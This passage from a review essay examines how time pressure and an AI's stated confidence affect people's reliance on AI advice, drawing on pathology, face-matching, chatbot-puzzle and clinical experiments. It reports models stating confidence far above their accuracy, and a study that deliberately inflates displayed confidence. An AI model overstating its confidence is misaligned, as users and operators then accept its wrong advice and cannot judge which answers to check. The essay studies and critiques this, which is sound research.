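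When the experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. They had too few cases for a reliable significance test and reported only the averages. If the 38 cases are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The claim about severity is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

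The experts' estimates became more accurate on average, but the changes that crossed the 25% threshold, and so could have affected a decision about testing, did slightly more harm than good. They crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may also partly reflect less consistent judgments rather than greater reliance on the AI. No group repeated the task without the AI, and anyone who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers. The measure counts all such changes as responses to advice. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, then ignores an AI estimate of 60% when judging the image again. If the second estimate is randomly 5 points higher or lower than the first, the measure averages 0.21. If haste increases that difference to 10 points, the average rises to 0.38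 even though the expert still ignores the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But inconsistent human estimates could also produce this pattern. If haste makes the first estimate track the truth less closely, it will also predict the final estimate less well, and the AI's estimate will gain weight simply because it too tracks the truth. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such analyses are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser have access to the same information.

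Reliance was also about 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience. It was higher when experts felt sure of their assisted answers, and slightly lower when they had felt sure of their unaided ones. More experienced people may therefore be better protected from bad advice, but Rosbach and colleagues note that they may also use good advice less.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) also reports that reliance rose under time pressure, among 28 pathology experts who judged 20 images in two rounds, two weeks apart. It has the same design as the first paper and appears to have the same participants, so it is a second analysis of one experiment, not a replication.

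That analysis concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with existing beliefs. The experts moved closer to the AI's estimate when it resembled their own mistaken first judgement. This pattern appeared weaker under the countdown. Hurried experts may have relied on the AI more overall and paid less attention to whether it agreed with them.

### Two seconds to compare faces

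The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues had more participants and a much more accurate aid. The researchers asked 129 online volunteers whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The instructions included the system's true accuracy, 92.3%.

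| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

The system helped most when people had seen the faces only briefly, raising their accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 12.2 points for people who had seen them for ten seconds. At every viewing time, people would have done far better by accepting all of the system's answers.

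Hua and colleagues take the more frequent changes as evidence that time pressure increases reliance. They also point out that people whose first answers are worse will disagree with an accurate system more often, which gives them more chances to change their answers. The extra disagreements could account for most of the effect. From the ten-second to the two-second condition, the share of wrong first answers rose by about 15% and the share of changed answers rose by about 20%. People may have become only slightly more willing to give way in any one disagreement.

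Hua and colleagues also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no significant effect. Seeing a wrong answer from the system reduced people's accuracy by 44% relative to its initial level after a two-second view and by 31% after a ten-second view. The difference was in the expected direction, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. In an earlier experiment with an easier test, the same team saw the predicted pattern but no statistically significant effects.

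Across the whole experiment, people switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. They were much more likely to switch when they had been unsure. When the system was wrong, they followed its answer in 33% of cases where their own first answer had been a guess and in 7% of cases where they had called it definite. Time pressure could therefore affect reliance indirectly, by making people less sure of what they saw.

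### "Cognitive surrender"

Participants in these experiments all received the machine's advice whether or not they wanted it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead let people choose whether to consult a chatbot. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender," and they argue that it goes further than ordinary delegation because the person stops reasoning about the problem. Their three experiments and a small online replication of the first had 1,372 participants in total.

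Every participant answered seven puzzles that have an obvious wrong answer and a less obvious right one. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems at first to cost ten cents, but it costs five. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. It gave a short, confident explanation either way.

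The first experiment had no deadline. Of its 359 participants, 238 could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The second figure doesn't measure how often the chatbot caused wrong answers. People chose when to consult it, and may have done so mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve. Its wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach unaided, so some participants would have given the same answer without it.

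Accuracy across all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat, is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 45.8% right. They got 71.0% right with access to a chatbot instructed to be correct, and 31.5% with access to one instructed to be wrong. The wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People consulted it only about half the time, so the drop on the puzzles where they did was probably about twice as large, or 27 points. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was false.

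The second experiment added the deadline. All 485 participants had the chatbot for six of the seven puzzles and worked alone on one. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
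| Correct on the puzzle without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The deadline did not make people consult the chatbot more, and it barely changed how often they followed its wrong answers. It had a larger effect on right answers, which they followed less often, but the difference between right and wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.10). The scoring may explain part of this drop, because Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, even if someone had read the right answer but not yet typed it.

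An analysis that pools all of the experiments appears to contradict this, because time pressure about tripled the odds of cognitive surrender (p = 0.044, with a 95% interval from almost no effect to nearly tenfold). But those odds compare following a wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, time pressure cut successful overrides by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. It raised failed overrides, where people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one, by about 8 points, to 14%. The share who followed the chatbot rose by only about 4 points. The deadline mainly stopped people from finding the right answer after they had rejected the wrong one.

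When the chatbot was right, the deadline reduced accuracy less among participants who consulted it more. Accuracy on those puzzles fell from 80% without a time limit to 71% with one among participants who consulted it at least twice, and from 52% to 34% among those who consulted it once or never. Participants chose how often to consult it, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the medical search study, in which a reliable aid eliminated the drop in performance under time pressure. When the chatbot was wrong, the frequent users' accuracy fell from 20% without a limit to 12% with one.

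In the third experiment, with 450 participants and no deadline, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more suspicious.

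Unlimited time made almost no difference to how often people rejected wrong advice in the second experiment, while pay and feedback together doubled the rate in the third. This suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle for these participants. Even with pay and feedback, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. The third experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few operators find out within seconds whether they were right to accept a recommendation.

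### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the aids' accuracy. The chatbot was right about half the time and the face-recognition system more than nine times out of ten, so accepting more advice has very different consequences in the two settings. An aid as accurate as a good modern system also makes few mistakes, which makes it hard to measure how often people accept them. Hua and colleagues had this problem, with two errors in each block of 26. Experimenters can add errors, but people may treat a less accurate aid differently.

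How hard a recommendation is to check also matters, and this depends on what the aid has recommended. Suppose an aid reports a target in an image and is right in 95% of such cases. The operator would recognise the target on sight, but needs ten seconds to scan the whole image at a steady pace. Suppose also that wrongly accepting the report and wrongly overriding it are equally harmful. If the operator hasn't found the target after five seconds, the odds that it is there have fallen from 19:1 to 9.5:1, so the operator should still accept the report. The odds reach 1:1 only after about 9.5 seconds, or after 7.5 seconds for an aid that is right 80% of the time. With a five-second limit, even a perfectly careful operator would therefore never be justified in overriding either aid.

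A wrong report that the image is clear is easier to catch than a wrong report of a target. The operator has a 50% chance of coming across the target within five seconds, and finding it proves the report wrong. Short deadlines should therefore most impair searches that find nothing. Consistent with this, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports that hurried people uncovered less of an X-ray image when it contained no target.

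Experimenters also impose deadlines on different parts of the decision. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at the faces, but not how long they could think about the system's answer. The photographs disappeared before that answer appeared, so extra time would not have helped anyone check it. Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds to read the puzzle, question the chatbot and type a reply. A deadline like this makes it harder to get advice as well as to check it, which may be why people consulted the chatbot slightly less.

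Rejecting bad advice also took more work in Shaw and Nave's experiments than in a yes-or-no task such as face matching, where someone who doubts that two faces match can answer "different". Participants who doubted the chatbot's answer still had to solve the puzzle. Many operators have the same problem, because if they reject a recommended diagnosis or route, they have to find a better one before time runs out.

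A time limit doesn't always create much time pressure. According to Hua and colleagues, people with no limit usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces, so few would have needed more than ten. Pathologists routinely estimate tumour percentages at a glance, which may be why a ten-second countdown made only a modest difference. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes several ways researchers create pressure. Some tell people to hurry, some give everyone the same limit, and others base the limit on how long each person takes when unhurried. A single limit for everyone may rush slow people while fast ones hardly notice it.

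Under time pressure, people may also stick with the first answer they had, whether it was their own or the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Rastogi and colleagues found the opposite when the recommendation was on the screen from the start.

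Researchers use "reliance" to mean different things. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) reports a missile-planning experiment in which people called on the automation more often under time pressure but showed no significant change in their problem-solving strategies. Those calls measure how often people used the tool, not whether they accepted what it produced. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far estimates moved, and found that they moved further under pressure while the number of negative consultations stayed the same. Hua and colleagues counted changed answers, a number that rises whenever first answers get worse.

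Separate figures for right and wrong advice are more informative than a combined one. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also more of its right ones. The researchers didn't control how long people took, so existing doubts may have made some people take longer.

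## How the system's stated confidence changes what people do

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, so people couldn't use its tone to decide which answers to check. An accurate confidence figure could help a hurried operator focus on the doubtful recommendations. Whether it does depends on how the system produces the figure and how people interpret it.

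### Where the figure comes from

Many recommendation systems are classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A neural-network classifier computes a raw score for each case and converts it into a probability. With two categories, the usual conversion is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

so a score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of 4 becomes 98%. The screen shows the result as the system's confidence.

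A system's stated confidence can be produced without measuring how often the system is right, even though it looks like a success rate. Training raises the score of the correct category for each example, even after the network classifies that example correctly. A large network can fit nearly all of its training examples, and its scores then reflect its accuracy on those examples rather than on new cases. Accuracy may drop further when the new cases come from a different hospital or camera, often without a matching drop in the scores.

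Developers can correct much of this if they have fresh cases with known answers. Nizri and colleagues trained a network to predict rain. It was right 79.5% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 8.9 percentage points. That error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The researchers then used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency of rain on days with similar scores. The error fell to 0.8 points, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 79.7%.

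Language models can supply a confidence estimate in two ways. Developers can read the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, although this also depends on how many other ways the same answer could be phrased. Or a user can ask the model how confident it is, and it writes "90%" or "almost certainly". That statement is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

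### How well calibrated recent models are

An extreme case of overconfidence comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to put a probability on each. An audit left 87 suitable problems. The model solved nine of them, but its probabilities implied about 54.

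| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The probabilities were far too high, but they still helped distinguish solved problems from unsolved ones. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself, and problems chosen because they look solvable will include many that aren't.

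On more ordinary tasks, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is smaller and varies with the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models on reading charts and on finding facts in a folder of financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% on the charts and was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, it stated about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. An analyst who had learned to trust its stated confidence on the charts would have trusted its document answers far too much. Other models were less well calibrated on the charts. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and being right 97.1% of the time. Sánchez warns that some of the document results are sensitive to how the automatic grader scored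 answers.

For an operator, calibration matters most near the top of the confidence scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average calibration errors of 12 or 13 points. Most models were overconfident when they gave their highest rating. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of less than one point at that level, and Opus 4.5 was off by five.

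Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that followed several chatbots through two years of updates and found overconfidence throughout. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 was better calibrated when it did more reasoning. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst squared-error score in that study, 0.367, compared with 0.103 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro (lower is better). This is a problem under time pressure because small models and brief reasoning are the natural choice when an answer has to arrive quickly.

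### People follow the label

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its correctness. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly.

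On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, the reverse was true, so the confidence label was misleading, and on the other five the label was "medium". Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched the AI's correctness and by 2 points when it was misleading, with a confidence interval for the smaller gain that just reaches zero.

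People were also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one when the AI's confidence was high. Fregosi and colleagues report the odds of this switch as 0.46 at high confidence, 0.14 at low and 0.07 at medium. This means people switched in roughly three out of ten opportunities at high confidence and one in eight at low. Low confidence was also harmful, because people with a wrong first answer mostly kept it even when the AI was right.

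In this design, miscalibration and high confidence are the same thing, although the paper presents them as separate causes of automation bias. Wrong advice counted as miscalibrated only when its label was "high", so the two have identical odds. The experiment tested whether people follow the label, and they do. Following it wasn't foolish, because most people had little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles, when guessing would give 20%.

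Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, which weakens the study. If the wrong answers labelled "high" happened to be more tempting, that alone could explain part of the difference. Oddly, medium confidence produced fewer harmful switches than low confidence, which suggests that the puzzles did matter. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend random ordering in future work.

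Participants also rated the advice's usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, but ratings were almost the same for matching and misleading labels, at 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore learn that people like confident advice, but would learn much less about whether the confidence was justified.

### A small exaggeration, and what warnings do

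Two online experiments, each with 126 people, examined the effect of an AI whose stated confidence is ten points too high on average. Participants identified which of three American cities a photograph showed. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

In the first experiment, the overstated confidence raised acceptance of wrong advice from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of people noticed the overstatement, which is unsurprising because they practised on ten photographs without being told the answers. Even someone who was told every answer would need roughly 80 cases to be fairly sure that an AI with a stated confidence of 80% was right only 70% of the time.

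In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the answers during practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and acceptance of wrong advice fell to about 32%, but people also rejected more of the right advice. The overconfident AI improved their accuracy by 8 points, not significantly different from the first experiment. A well-calibrated AI with the same accuracy improved it by 12.5 points.

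People responded to the warning by trusting both the confidence figure and the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. The warning's wording may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's stated 80% confidence would have put its accuracy at 60%, below their own.

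General warnings may be no better. In another experiment, people performed worse when told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice than when given a neutral instruction.

### What feedback can teach

Practice with immediate feedback has had better results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified which colour of dots was more common. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants made 50 judgements and learned after each whether they were correct.

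People initially accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They had learned what the AI's confidence ratings meant, rather than becoming more suspicious of all its answers, as people did after the warnings about the city photographs.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a short equation. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the person's belief that it is right, then

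log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the person responds to differences in its confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. The fitted starting values averaged 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. At those values a stated 90% becomes a belief of about 89%, so people begin by taking high confidence almost literally.

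After each answer, the model adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the error in the person's belief, and the change in *w* also depends on how extreme the stated confidence was. Suppose the AI is wrong at a stated 90%, and the person learns at a rate of 0.1. The person's belief that the AI was right was 0.89, so the error is 0 − 0.89, *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.51, and *w* falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The next time the AI states 90%, the person's belief that it is right is about 83%.

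People had more trouble learning how the system's confidence related to its accuracy when high confidence signalled a wrong answer. In that group, 44% never learned the relationship, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Most operators would learn much more slowly than these participants did. The AI was wrong half the time, so people had about 25 mistakes to learn from in 50 trials. A system that is right 95% of the time would make two or three, and an operator might hear about them weeks later or not at all. The overconfident AI was also easy to correct for, because its confidence was usually higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A person who used its stated confidence perfectly would have judged 97% of its answers correctly. If a system sounds equally sure when right and when wrong, people can learn from feedback to trust it less overall, but they can't learn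 which recommendations to reject.

### Confidence that spreads to the operator

Operators usually check a recommendation because something seems doubtful, and the system's stated confidence can affect how doubtful it seems. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes, making 40 decisions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone, and rated their own confidence throughout. Their confidence moved toward the AI's in the second round and stayed closer to it in the third. The effect was weaker for people who learned immediately whether each decision was correct.

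An operator's confidence can rise without any improvement in ability. For example, an operator might be right 70% of the time, know it, and check any case where their confidence is below 80%. After a month with a system that usually displays 95% confidence, they might feel 85% sure of the same judgements and stop checking, although they are still right 70% of the time. When operator and system agree, the operator's confidence also looks like independent support, even though some of it comes from the system. Li and colleagues make the related point that when people and AI share work, human confidence that simply tracks the AI's no longer shows which cases the person handles better.

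Inflated confidence could occasionally protect an operator from bad advice. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who called their first answer definite rarely gave it up for a wrong one. But an operator with inflated confidence would presumably resist good advice too. Some evidence also suggests that AI help can distort confidence even when the advice isn't unusually confident. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people who handed the judgement part of a diagnostic task to an AI became overconfident, while people working unaided were the best calibrated.

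### Clinicians

Most of these participants were volunteers with no training in the task. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 healthcare professionals, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The professionals first classified ten images without help, then ten with each of four versions of a decision-support system that was right 81% of the time. The first version gave only a diagnosis, and later ones added probabilities for each diagnosis and marked the suspected tumour.

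High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. When scores were low, the clinicians trusted and agreed with the system less, and took longer to make their diagnoses. This is roughly how a confidence score should work, since doubtful cases got more attention, but it also means that cases where the system is confident and wrong get less attention.

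The evidence is suggestive at best. The study had few participants, and everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. The confidence scores came from a working model, which was probably less confident about difficult images, and those take longer anyway. Accepting the diagnosis was also less work than rejecting it, because clinicians rated their agreement from 1 to 5 and had to supply their own diagnosis only if the rating was below 3.

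A clinician's response to a confidence score also depends on how well the system has performed recently. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of patients from written symptoms with the help of a simulated AI. After each case, they learned the answer and rated their trust in the AI. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI was well calibrated throughout, so a chance run of right or wrong diagnoses was apparently enough to change how much weight the doctors gave its confidence scores.

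### When exaggeration helps

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) make a serious argument for showing people more confidence than the system's accuracy justifies. They start from the observation that people ignore a lot of good advice. In their first dataset, people judging the period of a painting improved from 64% to 76% correct after seeing advice that was right about 80% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it.

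They used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The distortion only made the AI look surer and never changed which answer it recommended. For example, a confidence of 70% might become 80%, according to Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). The article adds that people often ignored advice given with 60% to 70% confidence and responded much more to advice given with 80% or 90%.

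In a new experiment, about half the participants saw the AI's confidence exaggerated and half saw the original. The four tasks included recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes, and exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all of them. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with people in Britain, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with exaggerated confidence. The British and American results combined are statistically significant (p = 0.009).

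A little algebra shows when this should work. Switching to the AI's answer helps when the AI is right and the person is wrong, and does harm in the opposite case. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *h*, the first situation is more common than the second by exactly *p* − *h*, because the cases where both are right cancel out. So if exaggeration makes people more likely to switch by the same amount, *s*, in every disagreement, then

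change in accuracy = *s* × (*p* − *h*).

If people become 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, their accuracy rises by 2 points when the AI is right 90% of the time and they are right 70% of the time. It rises by only half a point at the accuracies in the city-photograph experiments (70% for the AI and 65% for people), and it falls when people are more accurate than the AI. This fits the results of Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose AI was generally more accurate than the participants. Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped more on the two tasks where its advice was right about 90% of the time than on the two where it was right 78% of the time.

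People respond most to confident advice, so the AI has to be more accurate than the person on its high-confidence recommendations, not just overall. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, with the AI stating high confidence in half of its recommendations. If the AI is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, making people 20 percentage points more likely to switch to its answer on the high-confidence ones raises their accuracy on those cases by 5 points. If it is instead right on 65% of the high-confidence recommendations and 95% of the rest, the same increase in switching lowers their accuracy on those cases by 1 point, although the AI is still right 80% of the time overall.

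Vodrahalli and colleagues' advice was unlikely to fail in this way. They averaged the answers of earlier participants, so its stated confidence was high on questions that people found easy and low on hard ones, and the distortion kept the recommendations in the same order of confidence. Fregosi and colleagues present their own results as a partial contrast, and warn that exaggerated confidence could worsen decisions when stakes are high. The two experiments are compatible because Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated a confidence signal that was mostly right, while Fregosi and colleagues reversed the signal on a third of the puzzles.

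Nizri and colleagues found that calibrating their models did not do enough to bring people's decisions into line with the predictions. Decisions matched the predictions more closely when the researchers also raised high probabilities and lowered low ones, to offset people's tendency to treat probabilities as less extreme than they are. By the formula they used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%, so a display might show 90% when the calibrated figure is about 80%. Participants did not report more trust in the model as a result. Closer agreement with the predictions is an improvement only if the predictions are accurate.

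Exaggerating the system's confidence seems unwise in high-stakes work. It makes people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice, and accepting wrong advice may do far more harm than overriding right advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method could mislead users and isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test experts, and their participants got no feedback on individual questions. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount inflated confidence figures within 50 trials, so the benefit of exaggeration might fade among operators who find out how their decisions turned out.

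### Confidence and time together

Experiments that vary stated confidence and decision time independently are hard to find, so claims about their combined effect rest mostly on separate studies. Swaroop and colleagues crossed time pressure with the timing of the advice rather than its confidence. Rosbach and colleagues varied only the countdown. Rastogi and colleagues came closer, but in their second experiment some people got less time because the AI was confident, so the design can't separate the two effects. Srinivasan and Thomason inserted forced pauses when a person's trust was high. The pauses reduced overreliance, which suggests that extra time can counteract misplaced trust, but they depended on the person's trust rather than the AI's stated confidence.

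Haste may make people rely more on the confidence figure, because reading a number takes less time than checking an image. The pathology experiment offers a little support for this. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts relied on the AI more under the countdown but felt about as sure of their AI-assisted estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence in those estimates at an average of 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If haste doesn't make people doubt the result, and the display discourages doubt, they have little to prompt them to check it.

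The sequential-sampling models described earlier can predict either outcome. In the earlier numerical example, higher stated confidence could give "accept" a larger head start or strengthen the stream of evidence for accepting.

| How confidence acts | Wrong advice accepted, ample time | Wrong advice accepted, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Head start of 0.25 (lower confidence) | 16% | 39% |
| Head start of 0.5 (higher confidence) | 21% | 54% |
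| Added evidence of 0.2 a second (lower confidence) | 23% | 35% |
| Added evidence of 0.4 a second (higher confidence) | 40% | 45% |

Under the head-start mechanism, higher confidence adds 5 points to wrong acceptances when there is ample time and about 15 under a deadline. Under the added-evidence mechanism, it adds 17 points when there is ample time and only 10 under a deadline, because the hurried operator stops before the evidence has had its full effect. The deadline makes wrong acceptances more common in all four rows, but whether it makes stated confidence more *influential* depends on the mechanism. The experiments by Strickland and colleagues mostly support the added-evidence mechanism. An experiment that showed the same wrong recommendations at two levels of confidence and two time limits could distinguish the mechanisms.

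## Advice before or after one's own judgement, explanations and stakes

Designers who can't give operators more time can still choose when the recommendation appears and how much explanation comes with it, and can sometimes change the consequences operators face for a mistake. Each of these changes can make operators check the recommendation more carefully. But careful checking takes time, so methods that work without a deadline may fail when operators must decide quickly.

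### Making people answer first

Most decision aids give their advice before the operator has made a judgement. Making the operator answer first, then letting them revise, is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision to make the person think about the case. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions on AI advice.

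Participants in one experiment saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online.

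| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the forcing designs also seem to have made people reject more good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain on the other meals.

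The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a delay or a button. The effect also varied between people. Among those who said they enjoy effortful thinking, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The second group started lower partly because its members more often chose a different wrong ingredient.

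### The same designs under time pressure

Rieger and Manzey tested both orders in their luggage-screening experiments, where people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance whether or not people had the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance only among people working without an aid.

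One possible reason is that early advice leads people to search less, while late advice can make up for what a hurried search missed. But the finding comes from comparing two separate experiments, and in most conditions the person and the aid together still did worse than the aid alone. It does show that having people answer before they see the advice can work when they have only a few seconds to inspect an image.

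Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment, using puzzles that took longer. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a medicine that worked but wasn't the best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. To create time pressure, a timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. People in the answer-first group had another 20 seconds to reconsider. The timer turned red at zero, but people could continue.

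The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. When the AI's advice came first, they accepted 56% of the wrong or second-best recommendations with the timers on and 51% with them off, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). But the shifts without timers were a poor comparison, because people who had already worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. The New Mexico students described earlier also kept a habit they had learned under time pressure, but the AI in this experiment was much less reliable, so working fast was riskier.

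In the second experiment, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or with none. A score of 1 means choosing the best medicine every time, and choosing one that works but isn't the best earns half a point.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice-first, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
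| Answer-first, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
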